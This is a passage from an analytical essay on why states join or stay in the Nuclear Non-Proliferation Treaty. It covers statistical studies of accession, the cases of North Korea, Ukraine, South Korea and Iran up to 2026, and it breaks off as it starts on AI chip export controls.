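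But a government may have other reasons to refuse. Scheinman notes that states hesitate to give up civilian technology that could also help them make weapons, and it is more respectable to complain about disarmament than to admit wanting to keep that option. Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol and blames the slow pace of disarmament. It also wants to protect the technology in its enrichment plant from foreign inspectors, so it might well have refused even if the nuclear powers had kept their promises.

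## What statistical studies found about who joined and when

Italy, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine argued over the treaty for years and left good records of their arguments, but most members did not. Statistical studies also include the states that joined quietly, and look for what the early members had in common. At McGill University's workshop *Leaders and laggards* (2004) in Montreal, Christopher Way, a political scientist at Cornell, spoke about when and why countries sign. In 2008 Verdier tested his model of the treaty on the records of 157 countries.

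### Measuring how long states waited

Verdier used event-history analysis, as Fuhrmann and Li did for nuclear-weapon-free zones. The method follows each state from the year it could first join until the year it joins. The hazard rate for a given year is the number of states that join divided by the number that were still outside. If 5 of 50 outside states join, the rate is 10 per cent. Researchers use the method to find out what raises or lowers this rate.

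An event-history study can include states that have never joined, such as India, by counting each year they stay out as evidence about states like them. A simpler comparison of average joining dates would leave India out, because it has no joining date. The event-history method also allows for change, since a state may have a dangerous rival in 1970 and none in 1990.

Verdier chose a common version called the Cox model:

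*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …).

Here *h*(*t*) is the hazard rate of a state that has waited *t* years, and *h*₀(*t*) is the rate it would have if every *x* were zero. Each *x* is a number that describes the state, such as 1 if a superpower has promised to defend it and 0 if not, and each *b* is the estimated effect of the matching *x*. The basic rate, *h*₀(*t*), can vary in any way over time, but the model assumes that a guarantee changes the rate by the same proportion in a state's first year of waiting as in its twentieth.

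The data cover all sovereign states except the five nuclear-weapon states and run to 2002. Verdier's preferred model (model 4) includes 157 countries, 151 of which ratified the treaty. Together they spent 1,246 years outside it, an average of about eight years each.

### When joining pays

Verdier decided what to measure from his condition for joining, *a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*. The reward for joining (*a*) plus the sanction for refusing (*d*) must be worth at least as much as an advantage over the rival (*z*) minus the cost of a bomb (*c*). He derives the condition from the state's payoffs, which also depend on what its rival does:

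| | Rival has no bomb | Rival has a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Join and comply | *a* | *a* − *z* |
| Stay out and arm | *z* − *c* − *d* | −*c* − *d* |

When the rival is unarmed, joining is at least as good as arming if *a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*. When the rival is armed, the condition is *a* − *z* ≥ −*c* − *d*. Both rearrange to Verdier's condition.

Suppose that *z* is 10 and *c* is 4, so that arming is worth 6, and that the treaty offers a reward of 3 and a sanction of 2. If the rival is unarmed, the state gets 3 by joining and 4 by arming. If the rival is armed, it gets −7 by joining and −6 by arming. It stays out either way, because the reward and sanction add up to 5, which is less than the 6 that arming is worth. A superpower's guarantee worth another 2 would raise the reward to 5 and bring the state in. A milder rivalry, with *z* at 9, or a more expensive bomb, with *c* at 5, would also bring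 it in.

A state might also join, collect the reward and build a bomb in secret. Let *q* be the chance that inspectors miss the bomb and *s* the punishment if they find it. The state keeps its promise only if

*a* + *s* ≥ (*z* − *c*) / (1 − *q*).

With a reward of 5, a punishment of 1 is enough to deter cheating if inspectors catch every cheat. The punishment must rise to 7 if they miss half of the cheats, and to 25 if they miss four in five. Poor inspection therefore makes it harder to include difficult states, and Verdier expects the superpowers to leave more of them out.

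Verdier also explains why the superpowers did not write a more generous treaty. A treaty gives every member the same terms, so terms good enough for West Germany would have given Saint Lucia far more than it needed to join. He thinks Saint Lucia would have joined even if the superpowers had demanded something in return. Separate deals avoid this excess, but each one takes time and effort to negotiate, so the most efficient approach is to reserve them for states that a modest treaty would not satisfy.

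### Protection, rivalry and wealth

The model predicts that protected states will join sooner, and that states with rivals, or with enough money for a bomb, will join later. Verdier's main estimates from model 4 agree with it:

| Condition | What it stands for in the model | Change in the hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defence guarantee from a superpower | Higher *a* | +71% |
| Enduring rivalry with another state | Higher *z* | −41% |
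| Income per head well above average | Lower *c* | −35% |
| Population well above average | Lower *c* | −23% |
| American aid per head well above average | Higher *a* | +4% |
| Membership of the Rio Pact | Nothing | −57% |
| The years 1991–2002 | Nothing | +131% |

An enduring rivalry means at least six military disputes between the same two states within about twenty years. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the average. The Rio Pact is the 1947 defence treaty between the United States and most of Latin America.

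A guarantee multiplies a state's rate of joining by 1.71 and a rival multiplies it by 0.59. Because the effects multiply, a state with both joins at almost the same rate as a state with neither (1.71 × 0.59 = 1.01). If a state with neither has a 10 per cent chance of joining each year, it has a 41 per cent chance of joining within five years. The five-year chance is 61 per cent with a guarantee alone, 26 per cent with a rival alone, and 41 per cent with both.

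This result combines two averages. Verdier did not test whether a guarantee has a different effect on a state that faces a rival, which is what Debs and Monteiro's theory is about. The rivalry figure is also an average over time, because the assumption that rivalry's effect stays constant failed a statistical test, although the model as a whole passed.

West Germany, Italy and Japan ratified slowly even though they had guarantees, which the estimates link to faster joining. Their wealth and size account for much of this delay. A state well above average in both income and population has about half the usual hazard rate (0.65 × 0.77), and a guarantee raises it only to 86 per cent of the usual rate. On these estimates, we would expect a large, rich ally to join slightly later than an average state with no ally.

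Verdier takes wealth as a sign that a state could afford a bomb. In Western Europe, wealthy states also tended to have civil nuclear industries that their governments wanted to protect from inspectors, so income per head cannot distinguish interest in a bomb from the wish to protect industry. The guarantee variable combines American and Soviet guarantees, so some of the 71 per cent may reflect Soviet allies' obedience rather than a feeling of safety.

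A more serious worry is that the result depends on how the model treats Latin America. In Verdier's first version, none of the measures of threat or protection was statistically significant. He traced this to the Rio Pact countries, which joined slowly although the United States had promised to defend them. Guarantees showed a clear effect only after he gave these countries a separate variable. The estimated effect of American aid was also the opposite of what he expected until he dropped a measure of democracy. Both changes are defensible, but a researcher who adjusts a model after seeing disappointing results is more likely to find the expected pattern by chance.

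Verdier has no firm explanation for the Rio Pact result and mentions only a "love-hate relation" with the United States. Another possibility is that Latin American governments could renounce nuclear weapons through their own regional treaty, which dated from 1967, without joining the NPT. The Rio Pact countries are a large exception to the claim that protection speeds up accession.

The variable also has the same value in every year that a guarantee exists on paper. It would not change if the United States withdrew half its troops from an ally, though Lanoszka's work suggests that such a withdrawal would reduce the ally's confidence in the guarantee.

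Verdier's model leaves out nuclear industry and energy needs. Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, argue that help with nuclear power should attract states short of energy more than states with plenty of it. They also expect states with developed industry and science to give up more by joining. Verdier's income figures are relevant to the second claim, but he has no data that test the first. His data also could not capture Canada's threat to Italy's uranium supply, because the threat did not change Italy's population, alliances or rivalries. Fuhrmann found that suppliers did not favour members, but that finding concerns who received nuclear cooperation, not why states joined.

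### The slow years, 1977–1991

Only 47 states joined in the 15 years between the 1975 and 1990 review conferences, compared with 40 in the next five years. Verdier blames the slow period on suppliers having stopped working together.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group split soon after it formed. The United States, Canada and Australia controlled most of the uranium, while France, West Germany, Switzerland and Belgium were willing to build plants for enriching uranium and separating plutonium. The group did not meet for thirteen years, and its list of controlled goods fell behind the technology. States outside the treaty could find a seller more easily, which reduced what Verdier calls *d*, the sanction for refusing.

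Inspectors were also easy to evade. The IAEA had to agree the time, frequency and scope of its visits with each government in advance. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq, a treaty member, started a weapons programme that employed seven thousand people and stayed hidden for nearly a decade.

The superpowers could have made up for this by offering individual states more. But in 1979 the Shah of Iran, an American ally, fell and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which left the United States more concerned with keeping friends in the region than with the treaty. President Jimmy Carter exempted India from sanctions, and the United States gave Pakistan full military aid until 1990.

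To test this account, Verdier replaced the variable for 1991–2002 with one for 1977–91, and found that the hazard rate for joining was 50 per cent lower in 1977–91 than before or after. He argues that accessions recovered because France and Germany rejoined the American effort in 1992, after the Gulf War had revealed how much nuclear equipment Iraq had acquired.

The dates do not fit this explanation very well. Mozambique, Zambia, Tanzania, South Africa and Zimbabwe all joined in 1990 or 1991, before the suppliers reunited. Stricter inspections came later, with the Additional Protocol of 1997. Egypt joined in 1981, when the suppliers were divided, because it wanted reactors from one supplier, the United States.

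A variable for a span of years also captures everything else that happened in those years. Verdier removed the 1991–2002 variable because the period of the suppliers' reunion corresponds so closely to the period after the Cold War. His data therefore cannot separate the effects of the reunion from those of the end of the Cold War.

Measuring periods this way has a further problem, because a Cox model compares states that have waited equally long. The states that could join in 1968 all reached their fifth year of waiting in 1973, so a variable with the same value for every state in 1973 cannot help explain which of them joined first. The estimate must come mainly from states that became independent at different times. Much of the 131 per cent increase probably reflects the new states of the 1990s joining faster than older states had at the same stage. For Slovenia or Armenia, joining was part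 of setting up as a country, so their speed does little to explain why a long-standing holdout such as Argentina changed its mind.

### Whether members attract more members

Kaplow also asks why states joined at different rates over time. He thinks the usual explanation, American pressure, accounts for this poorly. Using membership data, he finds that states join when the regime looks effective. They judge this by how many states belong, how strong the inspections are, how well members enforce the rules and how much members have cooperated in the past.

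Kaplow's finding goes against a common belief that stricter agreements have fewer members. He argues that strict inspection can attract a state because its rivals will be inspected too.

Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, explains the reasoning with a threshold, the share of other states that must comply before a government finds compliance worthwhile. A government that needs 60 per cent and expects 50 will cheat, but it will comply if better inspections or a few years without violations lead it to expect 70. He tested this on violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong support. But those violations were by states already bound by the rules, so the test is only indirect evidence of how states decide whether to join.

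Verdier, by contrast, found no evidence that states became more likely to join as membership grew. In three of his four models, states joined more slowly when the treaty had more members, and in model 4 the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero. He concluded that states do not join in order to conform. His findings also count against Lee and Nacht's description of the accessions of the early 1990s as a cascade in which almost every state adopted the norm against new nuclear weapons.

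Part of the disagreement comes from Verdier's use of the total number of members. That total was the same for every state in a given year, such as 1973, so his estimate again depends heavily on comparing newer states with older ones. Using a total also gives every member equal weight. Kaplow accepts that one state's behaviour may be especially reassuring, and Sweden in the 1960s cared far more about West Germany than about the number of members.

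Verdier's results contain some evidence for this narrower kind of reciprocity, although he says little about it. He measured how many of a state's neighbours had already ratified, giving more weight to powerful ones. His estimate for model 4 implies that the hazard rate for joining was about 50 per cent higher for a state whose neighbours had all ratified than for one whose neighbours had not. The estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Neighbours may also join at around the same time for a shared reason, as the Central Asian republics did after the Soviet Union broke up.

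So both studies could be right if governments care more about particular states and about enforcement than about the total. Kaplow's account is harder to reconcile with the events of 1991. For most of the 1980s Iraq's weapons programme was secret, and the non-proliferation regime looked more effective than it was. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a treaty member, had cheated on a large scale while under inspection. If perceived effectiveness drives accession, this should have discouraged states from joining, but they joined faster. Kaplow could reply that the response impressed governments, since the discovery led to tighter export controls and later to stronger inspections. That may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because both a scandal and the reaction to it can count as information about the regime.

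His objection to the pressure explanation is also weaker than it seems, because pressure changed over time too, above all after India's test in 1974. Coe and Vaynman's data on how the superpowers reacted to holdouts may be a better test of pressure than a theory that assumes constant pressure.

### Whether joining restrains a state

Governments choose whether to join the treaty, and those that want a bomb are more likely to refuse. If a state joins and never builds one, the treaty may have stopped it, or the state may have joined because it did not want a bomb. In a 2010 CISAC seminar at Stanford, *Paper Tigers or Barriers to Proliferation*, Way and Karthika Sasikumar discussed what accessions show about the treaty's effectiveness.

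A made-up example shows how misleading this selection effect can be. Of 100 states, 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons, and all 80 join the treaty. The other 20 want a bomb, but 5 of them join anyway. The treaty changes no state's plans, yet only 6 per cent of members are seeking a bomb, compared with all of the non-members. From that comparison, we might wrongly credit the treaty with a huge effect.

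Verdier's results suggest the problem is real. The conditions that delay accession, such as rivalry and wealth, are largely those that earlier studies linked to weapons programmes. He concludes that we can treat the decision to build a bomb and the decision to join as "one and the same".

*Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes three kinds of member that look the same in the data. Some states never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by joining. Others wanted one but joined reluctantly, under pressure or for the technology, and then found a weapons programme too difficult or dangerous. In the third group, one government joined willingly and a later one regretted it but could not expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but all three have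 a reason to claim that they never wanted a bomb.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection in a 2016 article, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*. As CSIS explains, they first estimated how likely each state was to ratify in a given year, based on its circumstances. They then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join, so that a state with no enemies was not compared with one like Pakistan. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for a member.

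The method works only if the estimates of who would join include every important factor. Suppose two states have similar rivals, allies and incomes, but only one ratifies. The other government may have stayed out because it secretly wants a bomb. Matching states on observable traits does not remove this difference, and governments with such plans take care to hide them. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge the problem. Their checks indicate that a hidden factor would need quite a large effect to reverse their result, but a firm intention to build a bomb might well have one.

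CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far to whether treaty membership reduces proliferation, but doubts that the question can ever be answered with certainty, since nobody can assign states to the treaty at random. Changing one or two dates can also change a result, because few states have tried to build a bomb and historians disagree about when some programmes began and ended. Of thirteen statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

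Case histories can sometimes show whether a government decided against nuclear weapons before or after it joined. Egypt and South Africa had given up their weapons programmes before joining, and Sweden was already ending its own, so joining mostly formalised an earlier decision. South Korea joined with a programme under way, but separate American and Canadian pressure had much to do with ending it. In none of the four cases did the treaty itself clearly change a government's mind, though it may have made the decision to give up weapons harder to reverse.

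A treaty that only recorded intentions could still reduce proliferation. Kaplow (2015) argues that when states can choose among several related agreements, their pattern of membership reveals what they want. A government that can tell from this pattern that its neighbour has no interest in a bomb has less reason to build one itself. If so, Fuhrmann and Lupu's comparison would miss some of the treaty's effect, because a non-member would also feel safer when its neighbours joined.

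## 2003–2026: why members have stayed

A state may stay in the treaty after its reason for joining has disappeared. Egypt ratified in 1981 because it wanted American reactors, and it is still a member even though it never got them. Italy, which joined in 1975 to protect its uranium supply, has also stayed, although it closed its last nuclear power stations in 1990.

Members have stayed partly out of inertia. A divided government that has not ratified the treaty stays out, as West Germany's did in 1968. Once a state has ratified, the same division keeps it in, because someone would have to propose withdrawal, win the argument and justify the decision to the Security Council. Decades of uneventful membership are therefore weak evidence of why a state stays, and how members responded to events that gave them a new reason to leave is better evidence.

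### What leaving costs

The IAEA inspects a member without nuclear weapons under an agreement that lasts only as long as the state's membership. A state that left would have to negotiate new inspections before any treaty member could legally sell it reactors or fuel. Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has gone beyond the treaty by limiting sales to states that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, and a state that left to build a bomb would be unlikely to agree to that. Losing these supplies would soon hurt South Korea, which gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear power and imports its uranium, but would not affect a state without nuclear power, such as Fiji.

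Leaving the treaty also arouses more suspicion than staying out once did. In 1975 dozens of states were outside the treaty, and most had no interest in a bomb. Today every United Nations member outside it except South Sudan has nuclear weapons or almost certainly does. Withdrawal would not in itself mean that Iran was going to build weapons, as UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* notes, but its neighbours would probably plan for them anyway.

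Sanctions for leaving the treaty would hurt a trading state far more than a state already under heavy sanctions. *Durable institution under fire?* points out that the United States can use its central place in world finance to punish both a target and the foreign companies that deal with it. The article cites research in which the threat of such sanctions deterred the states most exposed to American pressure. It also cites a study in which North Korea and Iran stepped up their nuclear work when sanctions tightened.

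An enemy might also attack a state that announced its withdrawal, and the three months' notice that Article X requires would give the enemy time to prepare. Membership does not protect a state from attack. Iran was a member when it was attacked in 2025. But a notice of withdrawal would give an attacker a better excuse.

### What members can do without leaving

The treaty bans nuclear weapons but lets members enrich uranium and separate plutonium, the hardest steps towards a bomb, under inspection. Japan has built plants for both, and Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium. A member can therefore cut the time it would need to build a weapon from many years to perhaps a few months while complying with the treaty. After North Korea left, American officials worried that other states would acquire the technology as members, then leave and use it. They proposed a stricter withdrawal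 clause at the 2010 review conference, but China and Russia did not support them.

Members may also use nuclear fuel in military submarines. South Korea plans at least three, fuelled by low-enriched uranium, with the first due to enter service in the late 2030s, according to Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026). They would carry conventional weapons. The project stems from agreements that Presidents Lee Jae Myung and Donald Trump reached in October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). Because submarine fuel has to be enriched, the project also gives South Korea a publicly defensible reason to want an enrichment plant.

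Let *b* be the value of a bomb to a state, *n* the value of being able to build one quickly while remaining a member, and *x* the cost of leaving. Leaving pays only if

*b* − *n* > *x*.

An enrichment plant raises *n*, which makes leaving less attractive. But it can also lower *x*, because a state that needs three months to finish a bomb is exposed to attack for less time than one that needs five years. The same plant can therefore keep a state in the treaty while its region is calm and make leaving easier in a crisis.

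### North Korea leaves

Each of the main explanations implies that some members should have left after a particular shock.

| Shock | Explanation that predicts exits | Members most likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's withdrawal, 2003 | Regional reciprocity | South Korea and Japan |
| India's exemption from supplier rules, 2008 | Treaty bargain: Article IV | States that joined to get fuel or reactors |
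| Russia's attacks on Ukraine, 2014 and 2022 | Security assurances | Ukraine |
| Doubts about American protection | Security guarantees | South Korea, Poland and Germany |
| Attacks on Iran's inspected sites, 2025 and 2026 | Security, and a lower cost of leaving | Iran |
| A third failed review conference, 2026 | Treaty bargain: Article VI | States that care most about disarmament |

None of the states in the last column had left by late November 2026.

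The loss of its patron best explains North Korea's withdrawal. The Soviet Union pressed North Korea to join in 1985 and collapsed six years later. A state that joined only to satisfy a patron should leave when the patron can no longer insist. North Korea first gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect two suspect sites, but suspended the notice a day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

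South Korea and Japan then had a hostile neighbour, North Korea, with nuclear weapons and no treaty obligations. By the reciprocity argument, they should have left the treaty too, but they stayed. Both had American protection and depended on foreign trade, so security guarantees and the cost of leaving could explain their restraint equally well.

North Korea has suffered less for leaving the treaty than the Security Council intended. After the 2006 test the Council banned sales of weapons, missile technology and luxury goods to it, but *Durable institution under fire?* cites a finding that governments did little to enforce the bans. Later sanctions were harsher, but from 2018 China increasingly called for relief, and Russia came to rely on North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*.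 In September 2026 South Korea's President Lee called the sanctions "not particularly effective anyway". The Straits Times' *South Korea’s Lee Jae Myung urges US to ease North Korea sanctions* reports that he wants to offer relief from them in exchange for a freeze, because the North may now be adding 10 to 20 weapons a year. Other governments can see that a poor and isolated state with little trade to lose left the treaty, built an arsenal and survived.

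### India buys fuel from outside

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its 1992 rule, at the request of the United States. India opened its civilian reactors to inspectors, kept its military plants closed to them and promised to continue its voluntary halt to testing. It has since bought uranium from Kazakhstan and Canada, both members of the treaty. If states belonged to the treaty mainly for Article IV, the exemption should have weakened their commitment, because a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty now had much of what they had given up weapons to get.

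No member left the treaty over India's exemption. The exemption made membership less valuable by comparison, but it hardly changed what a member would lose by leaving, because the suppliers had made it for India alone. Pakistan wanted the same treatment and did not get it. India had also spent more than thirty years largely cut off from foreign suppliers, and it had never broken a promise under the treaty. A member that left to build a bomb would have a much weaker case for an exemption and might have to wait just as long for one.

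### Ukraine stays after the assurances fail

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, breaking its promises in the Budapest Memorandum. Under its own 1994 law on joining the treaty, Ukraine could treat these attacks as grounds for withdrawal, which gave it a stronger legal case for leaving than almost any other member has had. A few days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky told a conference in Munich that the decisions of 1994 might be in doubt, but Ukraine did not give notice of withdrawal.

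The risks of leaving the treaty explain well why Ukraine stayed. It was fighting with weapons and money from governments that opposed any new nuclear state. Trying to build a bomb would have put that support at risk, and the bomb would have taken years to build, too late to use in the war.

Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine made other states want stronger protection. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and Sweden, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a formal ally, followed in 2024. Both could see that Russia had attacked Ukraine, which had security assurances, but had not attacked a country with an American guarantee. This is some of the best evidence that guarantees keep states from wanting nuclear weapons, but it also means that the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on whether allies believe the guarantee.

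### Doubts about American protection

If Lanoszka is right that allies judge a guarantee by the troops behind it, South Korea should be uneasy. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear-powered, not nuclear-armed* quotes an assessment by the Korea Economic Institute of America that Trump had recently ordered cuts to joint military exercises and that his administration had raised the possibility of withdrawing some troops.

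South Koreans increasingly say they want a nuclear bomb. In a July 2026 poll for Seoul National University, a record 61.1 per cent supported one, up from 51.8 per cent a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *Less than 40 % of S. Koreans say unification with N. Korea necessary* (2026). A separate Gallup poll in August found 65 per cent in favour. The university's institute warned against assuming that its respondents had weighed the costs or the diplomatic pressure that would follow. This caveat is serious because the costs of leaving the treaty are the main thing holding the government back.

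South Korea's President Lee said in June 2026 that "we cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves". Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation* reports that he was worried about a domino effect in the region, while Sputnik notes that South Korean officials have repeatedly cited the threat of sanctions. An American survey described in Dang (2026), *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, gives some support to the first worry. It suggests that if either Japan or South Korea acquired a bomb, support for one could rise quickly in the other. Each country may therefore be staying in the treaty because the other is, but both could leave if one sought a bomb.

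By building a bomb, South Korea would also risk losing the American protection it still has. In an August 2026 survey of Americans, 71 per cent favoured using American troops to defend South Korea against a Northern invasion, and the same share opposed a South Korean bomb. The risk of losing protection gives South Korea good reason to hold back if it doubts the American guarantee only a little, but not if it has given up on the guarantee, which is when it would most want a bomb.

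Polish and German leaders have responded to similar doubts by looking for another protector. In early 2025 Friedrich Merz, soon to become German chancellor, called for talks with France and Britain about nuclear protection. The Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told his parliament that Poland was discussing the French deterrent with Paris and should also consider its own nuclear options. France has since announced an expansion of its nuclear forces, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

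Germany and Poland could accept French protection without leaving the treaty, which forbids France to give them nuclear weapons or control over such weapons but does not stop it from defending them. Germany would also gain less than South Korea by leaving, because it renounced nuclear weapons again in the 1990 treaty on reunification. Neither Germany nor Poland had given notice of withdrawal by late 2026. Doubts about American protection have revived interest in nuclear weapons, as the guarantee explanation predicts, but so far governments have responded by seeking more protection within the treaty.

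### Iran under attack

Since 2003, Iran has had stronger reasons to leave than any other member. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak's unofficial text of an IAEA report, gives the order of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The IAEA's board finds that Iran has broken its inspection agreement by not cooperating fully over undeclared nuclear material |
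| 13–24 June | Israel attacks Iranian nuclear facilities; the United States strikes three on 22 June |
| End of June | The IAEA withdraws its inspectors |
| 2 July | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on how inspections should work |
| 20 November | Iran declares the Cairo agreement void |

A second war began on 28 February 2026. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports further strikes on nuclear facilities.

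The attacks shifted the inequality towards withdrawal. They lowered *n* by destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. They also lowered *x*, because Iran had already suffered the bombing and sanctions that might have deterred it from leaving. If the war also convinced Iran's leaders that they needed a deterrent, it raised *b*, which favours withdrawal too.

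Many Iranian politicians draw that conclusion. By late October 2026, members of parliament had registered ten proposals to withdraw, according to UA.News. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, the chairman of parliament's national security commission, said in November that parliament would urgently pass a law once the state had decided to leave. The state had not yet decided, and on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran was still a party, according to TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*. Withdrawal takes three months' notice, so Iran would remain bound until at least late February 2027 even if it gave notice immediately.

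When asked why Iran belongs to the treaty, Baghaei named the right to peaceful nuclear energy as one reason. Mehr News' *Iran not to drop its conditions under pressure, threats* also reports his complaint that the United States and its allies had stripped the treaty of its substance. That right is a believable reason for Iran to have joined in 1970, but a weaker one for staying after two nuclear-armed states have bombed its nuclear plants.

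A better reason is that Iran already has much of what leaving would give it. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Iran's only inspections in the three months to November 2026 were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran has not told the IAEA what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. It has also kept inspectors out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA says it cannot confirm that Iran has diverted no nuclear material, though this does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Formal withdrawal would add little secrecy, and Iran's enemies would then know what to expect.

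The threat to leave the treaty is also useful to Iran in negotiations, and Iran would lose it by leaving. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran might withdraw if military action against it resumed, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). Qatar was meanwhile trying to arrange peace talks between Iran and the United States.

Iran's membership is therefore weak evidence that the treaty restrains it. Iraq also stayed in after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, while secretly working on a bomb. If Iran left, its neighbours would face the choice that South Korea and Japan faced in 2003, and some have weaker protection. The Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, his country would do the same as soon as possible.

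### The review conference of 2026

Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty. New START had just expired. The conference failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had. If members stayed because they hoped for disarmament, some should now be close to giving up on the treaty.

The conference ended in a dispute over Iran. According to Flatoff and Kimball's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, decided not to put the text forward. Regional disputes had also caused the earlier failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement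 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station its troops were occupying.

The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists many of the deletions, including a successor to New START, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely. The draft also lost its stronger wording on binding promises not to attack non-nuclear members.

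Flatoff and Kimball nevertheless found general support for the treaty throughout the conference. China called it the cornerstone of non-proliferation and disarmament. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries including Ireland, Mexico, Egypt and South Africa, criticized the nuclear powers' conduct rather than the treaty, saying those powers had shown too little flexibility. The United States made the harshest comment, saying that the review process might cease to be relevant after the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five nuclear powers that it was wrong to assume other states would keep their promises if the five did not keep theirs.

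Such praise is easy to give, and diplomats at a review conference are unlikely to call the treaty worthless. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describes the rhetorical support as strong and the follow-through as weak. The delegations' disputes are more revealing. Iran wanted the members to condemn the attacks on it, South Korea and Japan wanted them to condemn North Korea, and a large majority resisted American attempts to delete support for the test-ban treaty. The delegations would hardly have spent four weeks on such wording if they thought the members' collective judgement no longer mattered.

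### American leadership and its rivals

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes the treaty's nearly universal membership largely to persistent US effort. In *Durable institution under fire?*, a 2021 article with Stephen Herzog, she credits American diplomats, aid, guarantees and nuclear assistance. Indonesia showed little interest in the treaty for much of the 1970s, until it wanted power reactors. In August 1978 its research minister, B. J. Habibie, told parliament that ratification would lead to talks on foreign aid, especially nuclear cooperation. Saudi Arabia joined in 1988 under American pressure, after buying Chinese missiles of a type designed to carry nuclear warheads.

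If American power brought states into the treaty, they might leave as that power declines. Gibbons and Herzog argue that the treaty suits a world with one or two dominant powers better than one with several. With more great powers, agreement on new rules is harder, and a state under pressure from one can turn to another. Russia has financed reactors in Egypt and Belarus, although neither country accepts the Additional Protocol's stricter inspections. Gibbons and Herzog also think slow disarmament could lead some states to prefer the 2021 treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone.

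By 2026 much of this had happened. Members could not agree on reforms, sanctions on North Korea were poorly enforced, and Russia and China had joined Iran in blocking even a procedural agreement at the review conference. But the states that joined the ban treaty have stayed in the NPT, and no other state has followed North Korea in withdrawing. One reason may be that weaker enforcement makes it easier to stay as well as to leave. When the great powers cannot agree to punish a member for keeping inspectors out, that member can do more of what it wants without withdrawing.

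The great powers also still agree on the narrower question of withdrawal. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said Russia had no interest in Iran leaving the treaty, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*. Trump said he had talked with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at their summit in Shenzhen about how to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Baghaei replied that Iran consults its friends but decides for itself. Russia and China have softened the consequences of withdrawal for North Korea, but only years after it had left the treaty and built its weapons. Neither has publicly offered the same help in advance to a member considering withdrawal.

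## 2022–2026: unequal access to AI chips, and who would accept it

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. These chips supply compute, the processing power needed to train and use AI systems. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. By December 2026 companies in some countries could buy them freely, companies in others needed an American licence, and Chinese companies needed a licence wherever they operated.

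The United States restricted access to AI chips without a treaty. A seller can refuse to sell without the buyer's agreement, whereas Japan and Ukraine had to choose to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The chip controls therefore show how governments react to unequal access, but they are only indirect evidence of whether those governments would sign an agreement that made it permanent.

### Four years of changing rules

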